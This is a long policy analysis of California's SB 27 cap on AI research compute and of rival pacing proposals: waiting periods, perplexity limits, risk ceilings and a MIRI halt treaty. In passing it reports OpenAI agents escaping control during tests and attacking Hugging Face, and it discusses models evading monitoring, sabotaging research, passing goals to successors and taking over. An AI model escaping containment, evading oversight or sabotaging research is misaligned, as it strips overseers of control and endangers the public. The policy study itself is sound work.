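One argument for starting anyway is that training evaluators and agreeing on methods takes time, and supporters of the bill think there is very little of it. Even unverified reports would discourage large deceptions, because employees could compare the published figures with what they see at work, and a company that published false figures every month would need many people to keep quiet. The reports would do less about borderline classifications, which a company could use to reduce its reported research share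 without anyone telling an outright lie.

### The powers of the Office of Emergency Services

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, would oversee the limits. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter and adjust them. The legislature would therefore set the initial values, and the office could change them as models improved or companies' chip fleets grew. This partly answers the objection that a constant share allows more research as a company buys more chips, but only if the office lowers the share quickly enough.

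From July 2027 the agency could go further. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) lists four steps it could take:

- set limits on frontier research and development
- restrict the use of AI to automate AI research
- make developers spend a minimum percentage of their compute on reducing risks
- delay the use of new models inside the company

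The third of these is a safety floor. In *RTFB*, a commentary on this bill and a companion bill, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the powers as extending to "full speed limits" and even absolute limits on how capable models may become. On that reading, SB 27 gives a state agency authority over nearly every kind of pacing rule under discussion, and the research cap is just the first to take effect.

Before using these powers, the agency would have to find that AI was advancing at a pace that could threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. According to Data Governance Signal, it would also have to consider less burdensome options before each step. These conditions would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they would also slow the agency down. Officials would need evidence about models that only the developer has seen, and until October 2028 most of that evidence would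 come from the unverified reports. A company could also challenge the findings in court.

The AI policy literature contains little on whether an emergency agency is suited to this work. The agency would need people who can judge whether a research programme is moving dangerously fast, and the companies it would regulate pay such people extremely well.

### Penalties and enforcement

Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A court could order a company to stop a violation and fine it up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. The bill includes no criminal penalties. Lifland and colleagues think these enforcement provisions may be too weak.

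Whether they are right about the fines depends on the percentage of revenue, which the bill leaves blank. A fine of $1 million a day would mean little to these companies. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or roughly $137 million a day, so the fine would add less than 1% to that spending. A fine based on revenue could be far larger. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If it earns the same in the second half, a fine of 0.1% of annual revenue would come to about $33 million for each day of a violation, and 1% would come to about $326 million. Few companies would pay the second amount for long to keep some extra chips on research. These are maximums, and a court could set a lower fine.

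A fine will deter a company only if the company also expects to be caught, and the delay in verification makes that less likely. A very large fine can partly make up for a low chance of detection, so lawmakers have a reason to choose a high percentage if they keep the October 2028 date.

Bonta has shown that he is willing to take a frontier developer to court. In November 2026 his office sued OpenAI over the escape of its agents that summer and their attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests properly. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News. Bonta said he supports SB 27 as a way to address the problems behind the lawsuit. But because only the attorney general could enforce the law, enforcement would depend on that official's priorities,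 and a later attorney general might have different ones.

### Who supports the bill and who has doubts

Besides Bonta, the bill's sponsors are two advocacy groups, the Secure AI Project and Encode. In California a sponsor is an official or organisation that promotes a bill and often helps write it. Mowshowitz notes that the attorney general sponsors only a handful of bills a year and chose two on AI.

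Several people who work on AI safety at the companies welcomed the bill within a day. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported the two bills based on what he had heard about them, and did not want to reject good bills for being imperfect. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, was very excited. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent and said he hoped Google would support them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, spoke at the press conference. White quotes him as saying that companies "are not willing to risk falling behind" by adopting safety practices unilaterally, which is the basic argument for imposing the same limit on all of them by law.

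These people were speaking for themselves. White's report of the press conference includes no statement from a developer or an industry group, and Nanda's hope suggests that Google had not yet taken a position. Becker said people at AI companies had told him how "terrified" they were of the risks on the current path. Their private fear does not commit their companies to a particular law, especially one that limits the companies' own research but not that of a developer outside the state's reach. OpenAI supported the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, but only to develop the means to slow down, which is much less than accepting a cap next April.

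An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon has raised one of the few doubts from inside the industry. According to Mowshowitz, Roon thinks the companion bill seems good but has mixed feelings about SB 27. He supports other provisions but worries about the bill's central limit, a fractional compute cap, which restricts a share of a company's compute. Lawmakers could address his objection by relying more on the waiting period, but they would first need to fix the exemption for smaller models.

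Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 with some reluctance. A year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI could begin improving itself in less than a year and no longer considers it credible to wait for Congress. He still expects "some very good objections" to the main provisions. Bonta also said he was "not holding [his] breath" for a federal law of this kind.

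Lifland and colleagues reach the same conclusion despite their many complaints. They hope, quite optimistically, that the bill would gain about a year. They support it because most of the faults they identify are in thresholds, dates and definitions, which lawmakers could still amend.

### AB 1 and the other bills

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the companion bill, AB 1, on the same day. Her announcement, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), names the Secure AI Project and Encode as co-sponsors. Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, is a co-author. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, California's existing law on transparency in frontier AI, and place independent safety evaluators inside the major companies. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also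 extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Mowshowitz adds that it would treat AI's ability to improve itself as a catastrophic risk and give the law real enforcement.

AB 1 contains no research cap, but it could help with SB 27's largest practical gap. Evaluators already working inside a company would be well placed to notice if its monthly compute report was badly wrong. Lawmakers would have to give them that task and access to the records, and coordinate the two bills' timetables. Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to pass in roughly its current form. He makes no such prediction for SB 27, which he calls "a lot more aggressive".

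Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a more restrictive measure than Becker's bill, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the moratorium as part of a package that also covers human oversight and emergency shutdown plans.

### What must happen before it binds anyone

SB 27 is only a proposal. The legislature begins its main work on 4 January 2027, and the state constitution normally requires a bill to wait about a month after introduction before a committee can consider it. Senate committees and then the full Senate would have to approve SB 27, and the Assembly would repeat the process. If the Assembly changed the text, the Senate would vote again. During this process, lawmakers would have to fill in the blanks, and industry groups would have several chances to argue for generous numbers.

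The bill would then go to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Xavier Becerra, who won the November election, takes office in January. Adler has urged him to make the bill a priority. Mowshowitz says both bills follow the recommendations of a recent report by Gavin Newsom's outgoing administration and in some places go further, but the report does not bind Becerra.

The April date will be very hard to meet. An ordinary California law takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, at the earliest. To bind companies on 1 April 2027, SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency law, which needs two thirds of each house (27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members). It would have to pass within three months of the start of the session, and its most important number is still missing. If it passed with ordinary majorities in 2027, the cap could start in January 2028. The gap before independent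 verification would then shrink from eighteen months to nine, if the October date stayed the same.

For the bill's keenest supporters, a delay of that length could defeat the purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, has a median forecast of May 2027 for AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers, and Lifland and colleagues have medians later that year. If they are right, even the April date leaves almost no time, and a cap that began in 2028 would come after the period it was meant to cover. If progress is slower, lawmakers have time to fix the exemption and move verification earlier before the limits matter most.

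## The case for other limits: waiting periods, capability limits, risk limits or a full halt

A cap on research compute is one way to slow AI, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have each proposed another. A government could delay a company's use of its own new models, restrict how capable those models may become, set a maximum level of risk, or stop development altogether. Supporters of these limits mostly share the worry behind SB 27, that AI will soon speed up its own development, but they disagree about what a government should restrict.

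### Waiting periods

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of powerful AI are great and that companies can build it safely.

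Amodei's outline includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. He describes this as a spectrum. At the near end, AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the far end, a model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. To draw a line between these extremes, he suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

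In August, AI Futures Project had suggested a longer wait, perhaps nine months, as an alternative to its minimum shares of compute. It expects this rule to allow faster progress than the compute shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones, because a nine-month-old model is more out of date when models are improving quickly.

Suppose the amount of research a model can do doubles every 18 months at first, and later every three months. The table shows how much research the newest permitted model could do, as a percentage of what the company's newest model could do.

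| Waiting period | Ability doubles every 18 months | Ability doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 98% | 90% |
| 90 days | 89% | 50% |
| 9 months | 71% | 13% |

With a nine-month wait, the company loses less than a third of its AI help in the slow period and seven eighths of it in the fast one. The actual loss would be somewhat smaller, because slower research would also slow the doubling. By contrast, most of the time gained from a constant research cap comes early.

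AI Futures Project sees other advantages. The rule would delay any opportunity for a new model to sabotage AI research or pass its own goals to its successor. The public would probably use each model before the company's researchers did, which would give society more time to respond. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule, since it would have little effect if they were right.

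A short waiting period would gain only a few months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling of a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027. The median estimates, which come from wide distributions, are that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer than the wait itself, presumably because each late model also delays the ones after it. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% research cap would gain about a year, though they measure the delay to a differently defined event.

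Anthropic has started with less, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. If the company did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland's group would expect it to delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

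Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The postponement is at least six weeks, compared with 14 days for the other wait, but the group's model suggests that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because researchers keep working while the training run is on hold.

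These estimates don't account for a loophole in Amodei's wording. A company could improve its model a little every few weeks without any version counting as significantly more capable than the last. Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. A regulator could close the loophole by comparing each version with the newest one that has completed its wait.

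It is also hard to decide what counts as helping with research. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety work and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. Its alternative is a ceiling on the capability of models used for research, whatever their age. The group thinks a ceiling that never rose would be feasible within one country only if it were set fairly high, presumably because foreign competitors would face no such restriction.

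elifland and romeo wrote their comparison of waiting periods and caps in response to the researcher Evan Hubinger, who would rather block the internal use of new models than move compute away from research. Hubinger mostly has in mind a system in which risk assessments decide when to block a model. SB 27 would impose a fixed wait instead.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for a limit on AI capabilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a statement quoted by Landymore, Altman added that these limits could increase "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". A company could use any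 amount of compute as long as its models stayed below the current limit.

Such a rule needs a way to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity earlier in November, a measure that is lower for better models. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it gives every possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Suppose a model gave two successive tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its loss over those tokens would be (0.69 + 2.08) / 2, or about 1.39, and its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

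Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

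Perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on training compute does not. Tenobrus of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers perplexity much better than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

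Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which has produced some of the largest recent gains. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his figures, which use Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. GPT-4.5 would therefore have reached a limit on pretraining loss before the more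 capable o3 did.

Companies could also raise a model's perplexity on purpose. Kaplan thinks changes to training could raise a model's loss without weakening it, with almost no drawback. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z because it assigns zero probability to every token containing one. Since −ln *p* grows without bound as *p* approaches zero, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

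An auditor would notice that trick. Subtler tricks might involve changing how the model divides text into tokens, or training it to predict several tokens at once. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. In some cases it may be unclear whether a change is cheating.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing AI that departs from human intentions. A badly designed training environment (a set of practice tasks) can reward bad behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and 凤凰网 reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a perplexity limit could slow AI development but also make AI less safe.

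Larsen and colleagues take the first drawback further and find it plausible that companies could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That system could then probably build even smarter AI despite the limit. A limit on perplexity alone would also create an overhang of unused algorithms.

They point out that under almost every kind of limit, companies build up something they could use later. Under a research cap, it is chips that could move back to research, and under a waiting period, it is better models than the ones they may use. A stockpile makes a limit harmful overall only if the later acceleration outweighs the time gained. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would still be good, though less good than other proposals, and that companies could improve the standard over time. They would favour it much more if it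 also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms.

Kaplan would track three measures besides loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks they could support Amodei's waiting period. They relate more directly than loss to the dangers that worry him, but the speedup in particular is hard to measure. For example, METR and Tadepalli used much the same facts about Anthropic but disagreed about how much of its acceleration came from AI.

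The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a limit would allow any level of capability, provided developers did not reach it too quickly. Like OpenAI's proposal, it needs an agreed measure of capability, because officials could not otherwise tell whether growth was too fast. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, more than a year after Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers.

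### Limits on risk

Most of these people care about capability because it brings danger, so some would limit the danger directly. In August AI Futures Project called this the ideal system if the government could run it well. Several outside assessors, with about the same access to a company as its employees, would each estimate the chance that the company's operations over a coming period would lead to disaster. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a ceiling. The assessments must look ahead because a disaster could be irreversible.

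The group illustrates this with a risk ceiling of roughly 1% per company per month. In its example, the full-speed transition from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Three companies contribute to that risk, and Gan's model uses the same example. The assessors think regulation could lower the chance of a takeover to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

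Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent risk *r*, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *r*)^54. For a total risk of 40%, that chance is 60%, so *r* is about 0.94%, which the group rounds to 1%. For a total risk of 75%, *r* is about 2.5%. Each company would therefore have to cut its monthly risk by more than 60% to lower the total from 75% to 40%.

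The illustrative figure of 18 months assumes that the transition happens at full speed, but a company that has to reduce its risk will probably take longer. AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone. If the transition took 30 months, a steady risk of 1% in each of the 90 company-months would add up to about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the monthly ceiling would have to be about 0.57%. A monthly limit can therefore allow more total risk as development slows, unless the government lowers the limit.

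A 1% chance of AI takeover is very high by the standards of other industries. The group compares it with the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread over the hours in a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that rate, and an AI takeover would be far worse than a plane crash. The group would base the ceiling on what the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China, and would relax it if China sped up.

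A risk limit is attractive because it rewards safety as well as slowness. Suppose a company catches its model trying to pass its own goals on to the next model. A research cap would let the company keep using that model, whereas under a risk limit the company could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model until researchers found a remedy. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even if those algorithms were ten times less efficient. And they could advance faster when they had good evidence that doing so was safe, which would give society more time with capable AI that can help with safety research.

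Risk limits depend on estimates that nobody yet knows how to make reliably. METR has assessed risks at frontier companies with their consent, but its report contains no numerical estimates of risk. An AI takeover is also hard to define. A test such as "The CEO can no longer turn off their own datacenter" would give early warning, but people might not agree on it. They could agree more easily that AI had taken over once a billion people were dead, but by then governments might have lost the power to respond. Companies would also press assessors for favourable answers. Finally, a monthly limit would do little to encourage safety research that takes years.

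By the end of November, the group was arguing against relying on this method for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a system in which auditors block a model until its developer shows convincingly that it will not cause harm or escape control. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. He adds that a company close to a dangerous model has something worth stealing even if it never deploys the model, and that a promise to stop later is less convincing to other companies and countries than a costly slowdown today.

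These objections apply mostly to rules that look only at deployment. The August version would avoid some of them because it would assess a company's whole operation, including its security. Westover's other main objection, which applies to both versions, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would therefore have to rely on personal judgement under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and the companies might carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

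Westover would therefore begin with cruder rules while scientists learn to assess risk. He suggests a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a limit on research compute at zero or at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Amodei is more willing to rely on judgement. His outline, which Lifland quotes, would let the government block the release and internal use of a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined process that guards against arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports that power despite what he calls many huge problems, because the alternative is trusting companies to judge their own work.

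### A halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, propose stopping the advance of AI altogether. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to last until developers can proceed safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

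The draft suggests two thresholds for training. The coalition would forbid any run above 1e24 FLOP and would have to approve and monitor any run between 1e22 and 1e24. Developers could do smaller runs freely. Training OpenAI's GPT-4o took an estimated 10 to 50 times the upper limit, so the coalition would forbid another run of that size.

To enforce this, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid clusters of more than about 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At their rated peak, 16 H100s would need about a year to perform 1e24 operations but less than four days to perform 1e22, though both would take longer in practice. The chip limit would therefore work well against secret runs above the upper threshold, but someone could still use a small unmonitored cluster for a medium-sized run without approval.

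Better algorithms would gradually weaken these thresholds, just as they weaken the one in SB 27. The agreement would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments would look for violations through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so a run that used a new algorithm would be evidence of illegal research. Safe, narrow work, such as on self-driving cars, would remain legal.

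They prefer a halt because they think a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with human values. On that view, a research cap or a waiting period would only delay the disaster. They also want every country to take part. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between only those two countries might last a couple of years before another developer caught up.

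The main weakness, as Scher and colleagues admit, is that there is not yet the political will for such an agreement, which would require rival states to give inspectors physical access to their chips. Countries that openly broke it would face sanctions at first and then possibly efforts to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues thought the technical plan would be sufficient in 2025 but warned that advances in AI would make it less effective. Algorithms have improved since then, so the same thresholds would probably allow more capable models today.

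Some people want to slow AI development but not halt it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that stopping and later resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers pacing, in which governments speed up or slow down AI development depending on how well society is coping. Whether a halt leaves a country worse off depends on how the country uses the time and whether its rivals stop too.

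Lifland now wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, mainly to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He thinks that getting the risk very low would require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would need an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume development only as fast as needed to keep that lead. He sees a national halt as a first step in negotiations, which makes it easier to justify than one meant to last for decades.

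California's SB 11, McNerney's proposed temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, is much narrower. A state can act without a treaty, but it has no power over developers in other countries. How much SB 11 would stop depends on which part of Amodei's spectrum it covers. A ban on all AI help with AI research would include the coding agents that developers use every day, while a ban on only fully autonomous research might not affect any current work.

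### Whether these limits need compute records

Lifland thinks that nearly all of these limits would also require tracking how companies use their chips, because some chips might be hidden and a company could misdescribe what its known chips are doing. He makes an exception for a rule that simply shuts the chips off, and in places he calls tracking "at least highly desirable" instead of "necessary".

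He is right about waiting periods. An auditor has to know which model ran each internal job and whether the job helped with AI research. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would list the model behind each internal request and any research jobs that request started. Customer use also matters, because a company's staff could reach the restricted model through an outside account or use a competitor's new model instead. But the public would not need to see what share of compute went to research, and Lifland agrees that publication is less essential than verification.

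The case for requiring records is weaker under a perplexity limit. To test a known model, an auditor needs only the model and a suitable text. Records would help check that the company has not trained a better model in secret. But a large pretraining run needs so many connected chips that inspectors might find it with a list of large data centres and a rough idea of what each one does, without sorting every small experiment by purpose. Lifland replies that records are still needed to slow the research that would otherwise produce a stock of unused algorithms. That is a good reason to add a limit on research, but it does not show that a perplexity limit would fail without one.

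Kaplan's broader measures would be harder to enforce this way. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, which a company can spread over scattered chips, so inspectors who looked only for very large training runs could miss it.

Risk assessors could estimate the risk a company poses without dividing its compute into categories, though they would have to know about every important model it was running. They would need better records once a company exceeded the risk limit, because the government would then order it to stop some activity, perhaps a training run, and someone would have to confirm that it had not moved the work to another cluster. Lifland makes this point about safeguards generally, and it also applies to risk limits.

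The records needed to enforce a halt depend on what remains legal. If every chip had to be off, inspectors would need to know where the chips were and whether they were drawing power, but not what they were for. MIRI's agreement allows existing models to keep running, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training at each monitored site. This would require a form of compute record, though a much simpler one than Dean and Larsen's. SB 11 might require the most detailed records. If it banned research by AI but allowed research by people, the same experiment on the same chips could be legal or illegal depending on who had designed it.

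## The case against limiting research compute

Most published opposition predates SB 27 and concerns slowing AI in general. Much of it comes from President Donald Trump and his allies, who regard fears about AI as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The day after Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared in September, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he allowed for some guardrails but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

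David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. He put that lead at six to nine months in Moriarty (2026), *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He said of fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Sacks is also a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI and crypto, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a watchdog group that is very critical of him. He may therefore gain from light regulation, just as Anthropic and OpenAI may gain from rules they helped to design.

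Sacks does not object to companies slowing themselves down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him as saying that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". But he opposes suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and any approval process that would replace product liability. Under product liability, a company pays for the harm its products cause, so it has a reason to be careful without an official deciding how much research it may do.

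His position has two gaps. First, antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their work, so without a waiver each company might have to slow down alone and risk falling behind. The leading developers did sign a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but two months later VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there was still "no real enforcement". Second, product liability is a poor fit for internal research. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and no customer had bought them. California's lawsuit shows that companies may still have to answer for such incidents, but only afterwards, and a company cannot fully pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

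### Delayed benefits

The strongest objection to any slowdown is that people would wait longer for things they badly need. The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that promotes faster scientific and economic progress. In an August 2026 report, it lists economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the possible benefits of more advanced AI, and concludes that a decision to slow the frontier "should not be taken lightly".

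Nobody knows how large these benefits would be, but even a short delay could be expensive. Suppose that more advanced AI would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 5%, and that a cap postponed this by one year. The economy would then be about 3% smaller in every later year than it would have been without the cap. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, the loss would be about $900 billion in the first year. Delays could also lead to more deaths from disease. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year worldwide, so if a discovery that could prevent a tenth of those deaths came a year later, about a million more people would die.

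Supporters of a cap reply that customers would keep the existing models and have more chips to run them on. IFP accepts this, and thinks moving computing power and staff from the riskiest internal research to customers and new applications might spread the benefits of AI more widely. A hospital that cannot get enough access to today's models would gain from this, but a biologist whose problem is too hard for any existing model might gain very little.

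The harm from a cap therefore depends on how many of the expected discoveries need better models rather than just wider use of current ones. Funders could gather evidence on this by giving some laboratories far more access to an existing model and others early access to a better one, then comparing what they discover.

Supporters of a limit also weigh the delay against the chance of disaster. In the growth example, a one-year delay reduces all later output by about 3%. If a disaster would destroy all of that output, the delay is worth it once it lowers the chance of disaster by about three percentage points. Opponents can point to Gan's finding that, when customers may lose only a little, cutting research adds almost nothing to the benefit of more safety work.

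A calculation based on output also leaves out how much weight to give people who are already ill, a moral question that no experiment can settle. Those who would die of curable diseases during the delay would not benefit from the safety of people who live after them. Someone who gives them great weight will require a larger reduction in risk before accepting a cap.

### Weak evidence about the danger

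IFP tested three claims that it saw behind the "Pacing the Frontier" letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that governments should build the means to slow it. It found empirical support for the first. On one open problem in AI safety, for example, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. A simple forecasting model by METR predicts that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

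The effects of full automation are less clear. It might only sustain the present rate of progress. A shortage of data could slow progress, or AI might improve mainly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, without getting much better at messier work. IFP concludes that the amount of acceleration and the resulting risks are "less understood", and that the case for danger rests more on qualitative arguments than on measurement.

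When Anthropic published the report, its own tests showed capabilities growing faster since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup. That disagreement is now out of date. METR and Tadepalli dispute the causes of Anthropic's speedup but not that it happened, so the case for acceleration is stronger than it was in August. Acceleration won't necessarily lead to disaster, but OpenAI's loss of control over its agents makes that risk harder to dismiss.

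Despite its doubts, IFP wants the government to prepare, because the possible harms are serious and an unprepared government might react with something worse, such as a broad ban on new data centres. IFP makes 23 recommendations, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. CAISI would also write guidelines in advance that set thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would consider how to move chips and researchers to safety work, to protecting society, or to serving customers.

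This resembles the reallocation that Dean and Larsen propose, but it would begin only after a threshold is crossed. IFP says it is not arguing that automated research justifies such a step today. IFP also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute, but would not require it. SB 27 would require monthly reports and impose a cap from the start.

If the government waits for more evidence before acting, that evidence may come too late. IFP itself says the acceleration could arrive quickly and with limited warning. If AI surpasses the best human researchers in May 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast, the government has about five months to hire staff, agree on thresholds and act, though it has years if automation takes until 2032. Of the main objections to limits, the argument for waiting is the most open to further evidence. Companies could regularly publish how much AI speeds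 up their research, and outside testers could check whether capabilities are growing faster. Evidence about the danger itself will be slower to collect, because nobody wants to observe the worst cases.

### The power to set research shares

Under SB 27, a state agency would review the research cap every quarter, which would give its officials great influence over some of the world's most valuable companies. A company planning a two-year research programme could not know how many chips it would be allowed to use by the end. It would have a strong reason to please the agency, and a governor with a grievance would have a new way to apply pressure. These objections apply whether or not AI is dangerous. Even Mowshowitz came to support the bill because he thinks the danger is closer, not because he has found new reasons to trust officials.

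Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the agency that regulates them. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Patriot Post column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board. Erickson says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column, but the example is real. From 1938 the board decided which American airlines could fly which routes. In 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline), so the existing ones faced little new competition.

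Sacks makes a similar charge against Amodei's plan for risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, adding that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The charge is plausible for audits, which can cost a startup nearly as much as they cost Anthropic. It is much weaker against a research cap, because the burden of a cap grows with a company's research programme. SB 27's limits would also exempt smaller developers. Mowshowitz expects critics to call the bill regulatory capture anyway, and replies that it would actively disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

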